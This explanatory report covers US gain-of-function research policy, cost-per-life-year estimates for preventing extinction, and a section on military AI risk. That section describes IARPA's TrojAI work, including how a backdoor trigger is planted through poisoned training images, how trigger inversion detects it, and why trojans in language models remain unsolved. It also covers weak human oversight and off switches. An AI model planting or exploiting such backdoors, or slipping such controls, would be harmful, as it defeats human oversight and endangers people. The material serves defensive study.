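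Virologists who support the work say it improves surveillance and vaccines. If health agencies know which mutations help bird flu spread among mammals, they can rank the strains they find in poultry and decide which to prepare vaccines against. Wain-Hobson answers that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that the one after the H5N1 studies came from a coronavirus. That is a rather harsh test, since ranking bird flu strains is useful even if something else causes the next pandemic. But a strain may become transmissible through mutations nobody has studied, and the ranking helps only if surveillance finds the strain in time.

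Critics also argue that safer methods could provide most of the benefit. Researchers can compare the genetic sequences of existing viruses, study single viral proteins or work on vaccines that protect against many strains. Lipsitch and Galvani based part of their case on the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experimentation that came out of the trials of Nazi doctors. The code allows an experiment that endangers human life only if its benefits are large enough and cannot be obtained by safer means.

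*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, explains that Lipsitch and his co-authors know the code was written for experiments on human subjects but think its reasoning applies to other risky research. They therefore want reviewers to count only the benefits that safer methods cannot provide. Suppose a programme that includes dangerous experiments would save an expected 5,000 lives a year and cause 1,000 expected deaths through accidents, a net gain of 4,000 lives. If safer research for the same money would save 4,500 lives, the dangerous experiments would save only 500 more while causing 1,000 deaths.

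A health economist would reason the same way in comparing a new drug with the best existing treatment rather than with no treatment. The weak point of this reasoning is the figure of 4,500, which nobody can measure. Supporters of the experiments say that a result from a computer model or a single protein may not hold in a whole virus, so someone eventually has to test it in a whole virus.

The risks and benefits would also fall on different people. A pandemic that began in Rotterdam or Wisconsin would reach countries that had no say in the experiment. Some of those countries would receive any vaccine late, as poorer countries did during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

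### What a biosafety committee reviews

Universities already had committees reviewing laboratory safety. An institution that receives NIH money and works with genetically engineered material must have an institutional biosafety committee, which checks that researchers have suitable equipment, training and procedures. Institutions have 30 days to tell NIH about significant accidents and illnesses, but must immediately report any possible exposure to a pathogen in a laboratory at one of the two highest containment levels (NIH, 2026).

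Such a review mainly protects staff and people who live nearby. Suppose two laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of infecting a worker each year, one with anthrax and the other with a new transmissible influenza virus. A committee could reasonably ask both for similar precautions. Anthrax almost never spreads from person to person, so if it kills half of those infected, the first laboratory causes 0.0005 expected deaths a year. If the table's low column gives the other inputs for the second laboratory, it causes 1,000 expected deaths a year, two million times as many.

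A local committee is badly placed to decide whether the second laboratory should operate. Its members know the building and the staff, but they have no special knowledge of how a pandemic would affect other countries or what an adversary might do with the results. Their university also gains from the grant and would suffer only a tiny share of any harm. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) proposed requiring senior officials' approval for these experiments and having the government publish its reviews in advance. They also called for a common international approach, since a country's own precautions offer it little protection from an accident elsewhere.

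In August 2026 NIH proposed having the committees also review research on natural pathogens and toxins, and requiring institutions to report any release that could endanger the surrounding community. This would make local reviews more thorough, but they would still not assess the risk of worldwide harm.

### From review to prohibition

The US government first attempted that wider judgment in February 2013, when the health department began weighing the global risks and benefits of proposals to make H5N1 transmissible among mammals before deciding whether to fund them. It later did the same for H7N9, another bird flu. The 2017 review system extended these reviews to other pathogens that scientists made more transmissible or virulent, but only if the modified pathogen was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. The system excluded viruses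 found in nature, however dangerous.

COVID-19 revived the dispute, partly because scientists and intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy that combined the 2017 system with the older rules on dual use research. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy vastly expanded the list of pathogens and experiments needing review and placed substantial new burdens on researchers. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

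The day before, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH carried out the order by ending funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and by suspending funding for it everywhere else until the new policy was in place.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it infects, weakening the protection from a vaccine and recreating an extinct pathogen. Wain-Hobson writes in *New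 USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven come from a 2004 report. He thinks the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, which seems right, since both aimed to make a bird virus spread among mammals.

The policy presents the ban as a response to research whose risks clearly exceed its benefits, but its definition of serious consequences covers much more than pandemics. A surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system can qualify, and so can trade losses in an important farm commodity. The strongest argument for a ban is that an accident could kill millions of people. That argument is much weaker for an experiment whose worst plausible result is a year of lower poultry exports.

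Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can still be funded, but only after a new independent body reviews it and confirms that it is not banned. This category covers outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy gives no percentage for this or for the "substantial risk" that makes research forbidden. If an experiment has a 5 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible, one reviewer might want to modify it and another might think it is banned. Investigators who fail to recognise and report forbidden research can lose federal funding for up to five years, so some will probably avoid the whole area.

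The policy is similarly ambiguous about benefits. It states that dangerous gain-of-function research should not take place under any circumstances, but a footnote calls for weighing the research's contribution to vaccines and other medical countermeasures against the harm. In practice, reviewers may have to weigh the two when they decide whether a project counts as dangerous.

The review body must include specialists in public health, biosafety, law enforcement and national security, and intelligence agencies can share what they know with it. It is therefore better equipped than a university committee to judge what an adversary might do. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is not dangerous.

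The federal ban does not apply to privately funded research of this kind, although institutions that take federal money for life sciences must report it every year. Fouchier's laboratory could still pay for such experiments with European money. Federal rules also allow computer-based design of biological agents unless it involves a country or entity of concern. A White House office will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in the field.

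### Reactions and the position in late 2026

Supporters and opponents both criticised the rules' wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared the vague language would complicate the rules. The American Society for Microbiology said shutting down such broad categories of research would hinder the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

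In August, Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the Baltimore Sun that gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could cause pandemics. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, challenged them to name one case in which dangerous gain-of-function research had helped to develop a test, drug or vaccine. The mouse-adapted SARS virus might be an example, depending on the definition of dangerous research. Changing the species a virus infects is one of the seven outcomes in the definition, but the ban covers the research only if reviewers also think the altered virus could do serious harm outside the laboratory.

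Researchers were still waiting for that sort of guidance at the end of November. The policy gave agencies until 18 October (90 days) to set up the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to publish their instructions, though another passage allows 180 days for the instructions, or until mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, showed no NIH instructions on 24 November and described the suspension as still in force. NIH had said in July, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it set its own requirements, so even research the new body may eventually approve could not go ahead.

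## Estimates of the cost per life-year of preventing extinction

The two sides in the gain-of-function dispute argued about expected deaths. Some researchers have also estimated the cost of saving a year of life by making human extinction less likely. This lets them compare preventing extinction with ordinary medicine, using the kind of measure that NICE applies to new drugs. Their estimates range from 12.5 cents to more than $60 million per life-year, depending mostly on how likely they assume extinction is and whether they count people not yet born.

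### Matheny's asteroid calculation

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if extinction is very unlikely, because the benefit includes all future human lives. His example was an asteroid strike. He assumed that humanity would otherwise number 10 billion people for another 1.6 million years (about as long as *Homo erectus* survived), for a total of 16 quadrillion life-years.

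The chance of an asteroid impact big enough to cause extinction is about 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million over a century. A $20 billion defence system that halved the risk over a century would save an expected 8 billion life-years, at a cost of $2.50 each.

### Six classes of biological threat

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) applied the method to biological weapons. It sorted threats into six overlapping classes: incidents, events, disasters, crises, global catastrophic risks (around 100 million deaths) and existential risks (everyone dies).

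Millett and Snyder-Beattie had some historical data for the smaller classes. One review listed 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015 and 42 terrorist incidents between 1972 and 2014. Many were hoaxes, and the anthrax letters of 2001 were the only terrorist incident on the list that killed anyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one incident a year. They also found 18 cases in 85 years in which states used or may have used biological weapons, or about 20 percent a year. They halved that rate because many of the cases came from wars between great powers, which are infrequent. They put the chance of a disaster that kills thousands to tens of thousands of people at 1 percent a year.

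### Three estimates of the chance of extinction

History offers no such record for extinction, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried three other methods.

The first was an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave an engineered pandemic a 2 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and a natural one 0.05 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used these as the top and bottom of a range.

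The second method starts from Gryphon Scientific's assessment of gain-of-function research, which put the chance of a US laboratory accident starting a pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. It doubles this estimate to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that three quarters of the research takes place abroad. It also assumes that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would end humanity, which gives a chance of extinction of 1.6 to 80 in a million per century.

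The third estimate uses a power law, in which each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism had found that the chance of an attack killing more than *x* people is roughly *x* to the power of −0.5. About 1 attack in 30 would therefore kill more than 1,000 people, and 1 in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion. If there is one attack a year, and a tenth of those that kill more than 5 billion people lead to extinction, the chance of extinction is about 1.4 in 10,000 per century. A similar calculation for war gave 0.5 in 10,000.

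### The cost of a life-year

The World Bank estimated that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a century of this protection would cost about $250 billion. They assumed it would cut deaths from biological attacks by 20 percent but the chance of extinction by only 1 percent, since anyone trying to wipe out humanity would design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures.

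They divided the cost by the life-years saved, which they calculated by multiplying the expected number of events in a century by the life-years lost in each and by the reduction in risk. They rounded the human future down to 10 quadrillion life-years. The terrorism version of the power law gives 0.00014 expected extinctions per century, so a 1 percent reduction in risk would save 14 billion life-years (0.00014 × 10 quadrillion × 1 percent). At a cost of $250 billion, that is about $18 per life-year.

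The last column of the table repeats the calculation without future generations. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an estimate posted on an online forum, counts 7.6 billion people alive today with an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion life-years.

| Threat | Expected number per century | Cost per life-year | Cost without future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 100 | $25 million to $250 million | Unchanged |
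| Event | 10 | $2.5 million to $25 million | Unchanged |
| Disaster | 1 | $250,000 to $2.5 million | Unchanged |
| Extinction (survey) | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $5,000 to $200,000 |
| Extinction (laboratory research) | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $1.3 million to $63 million |
| Extinction (power law) | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $720,000 to $2 million |

Preventing extinction is at least 150 times cheaper per life-year than preventing disasters if future generations are counted. Excluding them raises the estimated cost of preventing extinction from $18 to $720,000 per life-year, because more than 99.99 percent of the estimated benefit goes to people who do not exist yet.

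The last column still understates the programme's cost per life-year, because it is calculated as if extinction would happen today. If extinction were equally likely in any year of the coming century, and everyone now alive had exactly 32.5 years left, the average loss would be about 5 years per person and the cost per life-year would be about six times higher.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie ran a similar test with a discount rate, which gives less weight to benefits the further off they are. At 1 percent a year, a life-year a thousand years away counts for about 1/21,000 of one today. With rates of 1 to 5 percent, the survey estimate implied costs of $770 to $52,000 per life-year, below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept. The power law implied $110,000 to $500,000, and the laboratory estimate $190,000 to $16 million. They conceded that ordinary healthcare would be a better use of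 money if either of the last two estimates were right, but argued that biosecurity spending should still focus on the worst cases. That argument holds when the alternative is preventing small incidents, but it is doubtful when the alternative is preventing disasters short of extinction, where the cost per life-year falls in much the same range.

### Weaknesses in the inputs

The highest of these estimates of extinction risk is 12,500 times the lowest. Prevention looks cheapest under the survey's estimate, but the survey is probably the least reliable of the three methods. Nobody had checked whether its participants were good at judging probabilities, and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes may well worry about them more than other experts do.

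Millett and Snyder-Beattie called their figure of 1 in 10,000 for laboratory pandemics "somewhat arbitrary", though they thought it too cautious. If the true figure is 1 in a million, the cost per life-year is a hundred times higher. The power law is based on data, but it extrapolates from attacks that mostly killed nobody to one that kills 5 billion people. Changing the exponent from −0.5 to −0.6 makes an attack of that size nine times less likely. The 1 percent reduction is also a guess, and better hospitals might not help against a pathogen designed to overwhelm them.

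They replied that uncertainty is no reason to relax, since even a small chance that the danger is much greater than expected raises the average sharply. That is true, but the average then depends mostly on the weight given to the most pessimistic guess, as it does for less extreme catastrophes. They advised governments to pay for research on the risks before committing large sums, which is more modest advice than the table might suggest.

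People can also come to treat guesses as facts by repeating them. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, corrected a report that said the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, had suggested a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year. The review had used that number only as a hypothetical value in its model.

A high risk that persists also shortens humanity's expected future, which raises the cost per life-year. If engineered pandemics have a 2 percent chance of ending humanity in every century, humanity can expect to last about 5,000 years, rather than a million or more. The survey's lowest cost then rises from 12.5 cents to $25 per life-year. That is still very cheap, but the 12.5-cent figure is right only if the danger nearly disappears after the coming century.

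### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Matheny hoped to be remembered for reducing the risk of extinction by one chance in ten billion. With 10 quadrillion life-years at stake, even that reduction is worth a million life-years, and at $100,000 each a government should pay up to $100 billion for it. Nobody could check whether a programme had achieved so small a reduction, so almost any project with a plausible connection to extinction could claim money ahead of an ordinary vaccine.

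RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes a calculation by the journalist Bryan Walsh that has this problem. He valued 3 quadrillion future people at $50,000 each and concluded that it would make economic sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year on preventing a cataclysmic asteroid strike, more than nine times the world economy. Part of the problem is that his answer implies a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction each year. At Matheny's 1 in 100 million, the sum falls to $1.5 trillion a year, still almost 2 percent of the world economy for a single rare danger.

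These sums are upper limits, and a sensible government would buy the cheapest effective measures first, as defenders of the method can point out. For asteroids, the cheap measures have achieved a lot. But once cheap measures run out, the formula still ranks a tiny further reduction in the chance of extinction above curing a common disease.

The problem is worse if the loss is infinite. *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (Rendall, 2007) quotes the philosopher Robert Goodin: "Infinite costs, discounted by any probability larger than zero, are still infinite." On that view, governments must do whatever they can to avoid any chance of such a loss. But Rendall thinks that nuclear disarmament could lead to a race to rearm and then nuclear war. If keeping the weapons and giving them up both carry some chance of an infinite loss, the rule gives governments no basis for choosing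 between them.

Finite stakes avoid that deadlock, but the formula can still give enormous importance to a programme that may do more harm than good. Training more people to study dangerous pathogens might help to stop a pandemic, or one of those people might start one. If each effect changes the chance of extinction by a few parts in a billion, the formula makes the programme enormously important, but nobody knows whether it does good or harm on balance.

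One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, say 1 in 100,000, but the result then depends on the length of the period being considered. Under the power law, the chance of extinction through terrorism is 1.4 in a million for one year, so someone planning year by year would ignore it. Over a century the chance is 1.4 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. Giving less weight to each additional future life also lowers the total, but someone has to choose how much less.

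The objection applies much more to some of these estimates than to others. A 2 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is not tiny, and anyone who believed it would have ordinary reasons for alarm. If the chance is 1.6 in a million, the case for prevention depends almost entirely on the size of the stakes.

### What the present owes the future

Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had overseen nuclear nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, objected to adding up future lives at all. Rendall cites Nye's book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) for the worry that future generations might tyrannise over the present one. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) argued that each generation owes later ones roughly equal access to values such as life and liberty. He thought this required a high chance of survival, but not zero risk or combining the interests of "centuries of unknown people" into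 one sum. He also doubted that anyone could know what such distant people would value.

Nye cited a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin that assumes the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent in the first year and falls by a fifth every year after that. The total chance over all time is then about 5 percent, and Nye thought people could live moral lives with that risk. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumptions, a 5 percent chance of a war that ended humanity would mean an expected loss of 500 trillion life-years. Most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so this figure overstates the difference between Nye's conclusion and theirs, but no plausible correction would eliminate it.

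Rendall replied to the charge of tyranny that justice between generations can set limits. In his view, people need not live in slums so that their grandchildren can live in palaces, but they have no right to make themselves safer by leaving a catastrophe to their descendants. He asked whether Crusaders with nuclear weapons would have been entitled to risk a holocaust over Jerusalem. This is a good answer for dangers that one generation creates, such as nuclear arsenals or engineered viruses, but it is less help in deciding how much to spend on protection against asteroids, which nobody created.

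Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote that most detailed philosophical work gives future people the same inherent value as present ones. Their calculation depends on the stronger claim that it is a loss when people are never born. Someone can reject that claim and still believe that a child born in 2300 will matter as much as a child born today, and therefore oppose leaving radioactive waste behind. On that view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but preventing it no longer has the 99.99 percent of the estimated benefit that comes from future lives.

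### The case from present lives

Supporters can also argue for the spending without appealing to the distant future. Matheny cited an estimate that ordinary valuations of life would justify $32 billion a year for asteroid defence even if people expected humanity to die out within a generation. At the time, the United States was spending $4 million a year on detecting asteroids.

Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of the asteroid surveys that began in the 1990s, which had cost about $600 million. Before the surveys, the chance of an impact by an object between 1 and 10 kilometres across was about 1 in 5,000 per century, and such an impact might kill 1.9 billion people. Newberry assumed a 1 in 20 chance that early detection would avert the deaths. On these figures, the surveys saved 19,000 expected lives at about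 $31,600 each. That is far below the $9 million or so at which US government agencies often value a life, but well above the $3,500 or so that the most effective charities spend to save one.

Newberry then repeated the calculation for the larger impacts that might cause extinction. If humanity stays on Earth, with about 100 trillion future lives, the cost is $18,000 per life, not much lower than before. If it spreads through the solar system, each dollar saves about 500 million lives. The conclusion that the surveys were worthwhile holds under all of these assumptions, which makes it far more convincing than the equivalent conclusion about biological weapons. He could also estimate the chance of an impact from a long record of past ones.

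Further surveys would achieve less, because astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids and the remaining chance of a catastrophic impact is about 1 in 120,000 per century. Newberry estimated that dealing with this remaining risk would cost $75,000 per life, but he left out the 1 in 20 chance he had used earlier. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life. Whether a government would accept that cost depends on the value it puts on a life, and Darden's *evaluating investments in asteroid detection* reports values from $45,000 to $18.3 million.

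The health programme may also have a good case of this kind, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie did not make it. Their table includes disasters that kill up to 100,000 people and extinction, but omits the crises and global catastrophes in between. Suppose the coming century brings one pandemic as deadly as the influenza of 1918, which killed more than 50 million people. If the programme has a 20 percent chance of preventing it, as the World Bank's figure implies, it saves an expected 10 million lives. At ten healthy years per life, and without counting extinction, the programme costs $2,500 per life-year, well within what health agencies pay.

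This argument supports only measures that also work against less extreme disasters. It would not justify a shelter for a few thousand survivors, which would do almost nothing to reduce deaths in an ordinary pandemic. Some specialised measures are cheap, however. In 2017 the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had a staff of three and cost less than $1 million a year to support, while its chemical counterpart had a budget of about $77 million. Spending $77 million a year on the biological treaty for a century would cost $7.7 billion. Under the power law for war, and counting only present lives, that spending would meet the $100,000 standard if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.6 percent. Nobody can show that it would, but it would put far less money at risk than spending $250 billion.

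### Recent benefit-cost studies

Economists have continued this work with more elaborate models. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by researchers at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, estimates that halving all human-made catastrophic risks between 2026 and 2125, from nuclear war to AI, would have substantial benefits. Unlike most earlier studies, it considers several dangers together, which matters because saving humanity from a pandemic is worth less if a nuclear war is likely to follow.

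The researchers still have no historical frequencies for these risks, so they convert expert opinions into probabilities. Their main model gives a life-year in the distant future the same weight as one today, and a positive discount rate reduces the monetary benefits. They test different rates to show how much the results depend on the choice, but no test can establish which rate is right.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* also surveys recent work. Shulman and Thornley (2025) argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude that the world should devote a significant share of its income to preventing extinction from AI. But Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue that expected-value calculations are inadequate for catastrophic climate change, because experts understand its worst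 outcomes poorly.

The Taiwanese researchers assume the 50 percent reduction, as Matheny did for asteroids, though he could point to telescopes and a deflection system as the means. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion on better healthcare would cut the chance of extinction from engineered pandemics by only 1 percent.

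## Warnings about badly designed AI from inside the US security establishment

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that nobody could reliably estimate the risk of accidents with new military technology, including AI, but that the armed forces should expect them anyway. He wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

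Danzig worried that American AI would go wrong, while defence officials often feared that an enemy would build better AI than theirs. According to the University of Oxford, he was a consultant to the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, so he was well placed to be heard.

### Danzig's argument

The United States tries to stay ahead of its rivals in military technology partly to deter them. Danzig accepted this aim but denied that superiority amounts to security. Deterrence cannot prevent a software fault, because it works by influencing people who are deciding whether to attack.

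Danzig was most concerned about technologies that are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. Engineers cannot check every state of a complex system or see why an opaque one produced a given result. A novel system has no record of past failures, and an interactive one responds to other systems that its designers may never have seen. Danzig expected such technologies to lead to accidents, sabotage and emergent effects. An emergent effect is behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when the parts work together. The opportunities for such effects grow faster than the number of systems, since five systems can interact in 10 pairs and 20 systems in 190.

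Rivals then copy the technology, often with less money for safety or less interest in it. An escaped pathogen or computer virus could harm Americans whoever made it. Suppose an American system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous accident each year, and four other countries build versions with a 1 in 200 chance each. The total risk is about 2.1 percent a year, and making the American system perfect would remove only about a twentieth of it. This invented example shows why Danzig thought the pursuit of superiority would increase the danger of accidents, and why he wanted to help even opponents control their weapons.

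### Lessons from bombs, aircraft and computers

Danzig drew on the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), an article based on his report, an interview and other sources, gives examples of each. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as expected because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Fallout contaminated more than 600 people. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. Neither detonated, but several safeguards on one of them failed in the same crash.

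Software is harder to control than nuclear weapons in some ways. Unlike a bomb, it can copy itself, rewrite its own controls, and supply the information people rely on when deciding whether to use it.

The main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Faulty sensor readings made the autopilot switch off, and a pilot who suddenly had to fly by hand pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. But aviation is also an encouraging example, because investigators publish the causes of crashes so other airlines can correct the same faults.

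Danzig had written about digital systems in an earlier report, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*. Its main point, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, was that computer networks give their users great power but also make them less secure. By the time governments understood this, they could not do without the networks. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England, using a method of breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost. Danzig concluded that designers must deal with loss of control at the start, because adding protection after people depend on a technology is extremely expensive and may be impossible.

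### The human operator

Military officials often answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve an attack. Danzig thought this safeguard helped little and was becoming less useful. Modern commanders see the battle on screens, after computers have combined and interpreted data from radar, satellites and drones. Breaking Defense describes a hypothetical AI system that wrongly attributes a North Korean attack on the electricity grid to Russia, so the person deciding whether to retaliate is considering the wrong country.

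This happened in a simpler form during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot missile battery wrongly identified a British jet as hostile. The operators had the authority to stop the launch but did not use it in time, and both of the jet's crewmen died. Seven years after Danzig's report, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) raised the same concern about nuclear command. Its advisers feared that human control might be necessary but insufficient, because AI could undermine the information people base their decisions on.

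Better training can help. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that Matheny founded, compares the Army's Patriot air defence system with the Navy's Aegis. It found that an organisation's training and procedures can make operators more or less likely to trust a machine too much. But in 1988 the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces this accident, the Patriot's errors and a 2017 collision involving the destroyer John S. McCain partly to how the military had developed the software. On that account, blaming the crew does not correct the underlying fault, which could contribute to another accident.

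Some defence analysts think people exaggerate the danger. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that the dangers people most commonly fear from military AI pose a low risk in practice, because armed forces use weapons as part of a larger process with other checks. It says the risk comes from how they use the technology, and that they can reduce it. This is a fair objection to the fear that robots will start wars on their own, but the other checks may all fail together if they depend on the same data.

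### What Danzig proposed

Danzig wanted the military to move some of its effort from planning for attacks to planning for accidents, and to design systems that fail less harmfully and recover quickly. He also recommended that red teams of outsiders look for ways a system could go wrong. He did not ask the United States to stop developing these technologies, and in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he complained that the department gave AI and cyber operations too little weight.

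One way to limit an accident is to build in an off switch. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was programmed to stop spreading after a set date, but by then it had infected about 100,000 computers worldwide. An off switch therefore helps most when it works faster than the system can do harm. According to Foreign Policy (2018), stock exchanges have automatic circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have no equivalent. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons Operational Risk* separates the probability of losing control from the consequences. If a faulty weapon attacks one wrong target a minute and its operators need ten minutes to stop it, it makes ten errors, and a hundred weapons with the same fault make a thousand.

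His most ambitious proposals were for rivals to agree on shared controls, joint contingency plans and systems for reporting accidents. Cold War governments agreed on similar measures, such as hotlines and inspections, although the negotiations were slow and the results imperfect.

None of this requires estimating the probability of a disaster, but deciding how much to spend does. If extra testing costs $50 million and an accident would cost $10 billion, the testing pays for itself if it cuts the chance of the accident by at least half a percentage point.

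### What IARPA did

Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, had already built some of these worries into how the agency chose projects. Danzig reproduced the checklist that Matheny's staff used, which also included questions about how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret a project and whether its design could make the technology harder to steal or mass-produce.

In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan completed *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study for Matheny, at Harvard's Belfer Center. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber technology and biotechnology, and thought it could change national security as much as any of them. They said the government should aim to keep the American lead, support peaceful uses and reduce catastrophic risk. To reduce that risk, they wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to set up AI safety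 organisations, and the government to consider which uses of AI should be restricted by treaty.

IARPA's best-known research programme on the subject, TrojAI, became public in February 2019, a few months after Matheny had left. It looked for hidden faults that an enemy could plant in an AI system during training. IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)* explains such an attack with road signs. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained system still recognises ordinary stop signs, but anyone can make a self-driving car ignore one by putting a yellow sticky note on it. Normal testing would miss this unless a tester tried a stop sign with a yellow square.

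The researchers concentrated on finished models because government agencies often buy or download them and cannot inspect the training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to find a trojan. The faster method looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but it works much less well on large models. The more successful method, trigger inversion, works backwards to find the trigger. For images, a program can search for a small patch that makes the model give the same wrong answer whatever picture it is added to. If a tiny patch is enough, it may be a trigger that somebody planted.

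Searching for a trojan's trigger is much harder in language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are 125 trillion possible three-word triggers, and an attacker can also use an idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger. Reese and colleagues call trojans in large language models an unsolved problem that has made traditional detection methods obsolete. They also found that models can acquire similar weaknesses without an attacker, for example by learning to recognise cows from the grass behind them. This supports Danzig's view that accidents and sabotage should be considered together, since an enemy can exploit an unintended flaw.

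The researchers also could not reliably remove a trojan once they had found one. They recommended testing by a dedicated red team or certification body before an agency uses a model for anything critical, followed by continuous monitoring.

### The fear of falling behind

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, gave more weight to the danger of the United States falling behind China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was one of its 15 members. In its final report in March 2021, the commission argued that the United States was unprepared for the AI era and that China could overtake it as the world leader in AI within a decade. It called for armed forces that were "AI-ready" by 2025 and for $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research by 2026.

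The commission also wanted better testing and a public commitment that only people could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify that China and Russia were complying. Its members and Danzig could therefore support many of the same tests but disagree about whether deploying AI too early would be a greater mistake than deploying it too late.

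According to a 2019 Foreign Affairs article, the perception of a race could push every country into deploying unsafe AI, more than falling behind in one would. Suppose full testing takes an extra year. A government that skips the tests gains a year's lead if its rival tests fully, and avoids falling a year behind if its rival skips them too. Both governments may therefore skip the tests, which would leave the military balance unchanged and their weapons more dangerous.

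*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military spending on AI was far too small to meet the usual definition of an arms race, but accepts that a perceived race could make governments cut corners. Commanders still have their own reasons to test weapons, since an unreliable one may kill their own soldiers. This incentive helps catch frequent failures, which they will see in training, but is less effective for a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses.

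The military also tends to expect too much of new weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes this to a "can-do" culture, competition between the services, and managers who exaggerate to win funding. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun that never reached the fleet, and cancelled it in 2021. A flawed AI model could spread much further, because software is easy to copy.

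### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023, defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often think it does.

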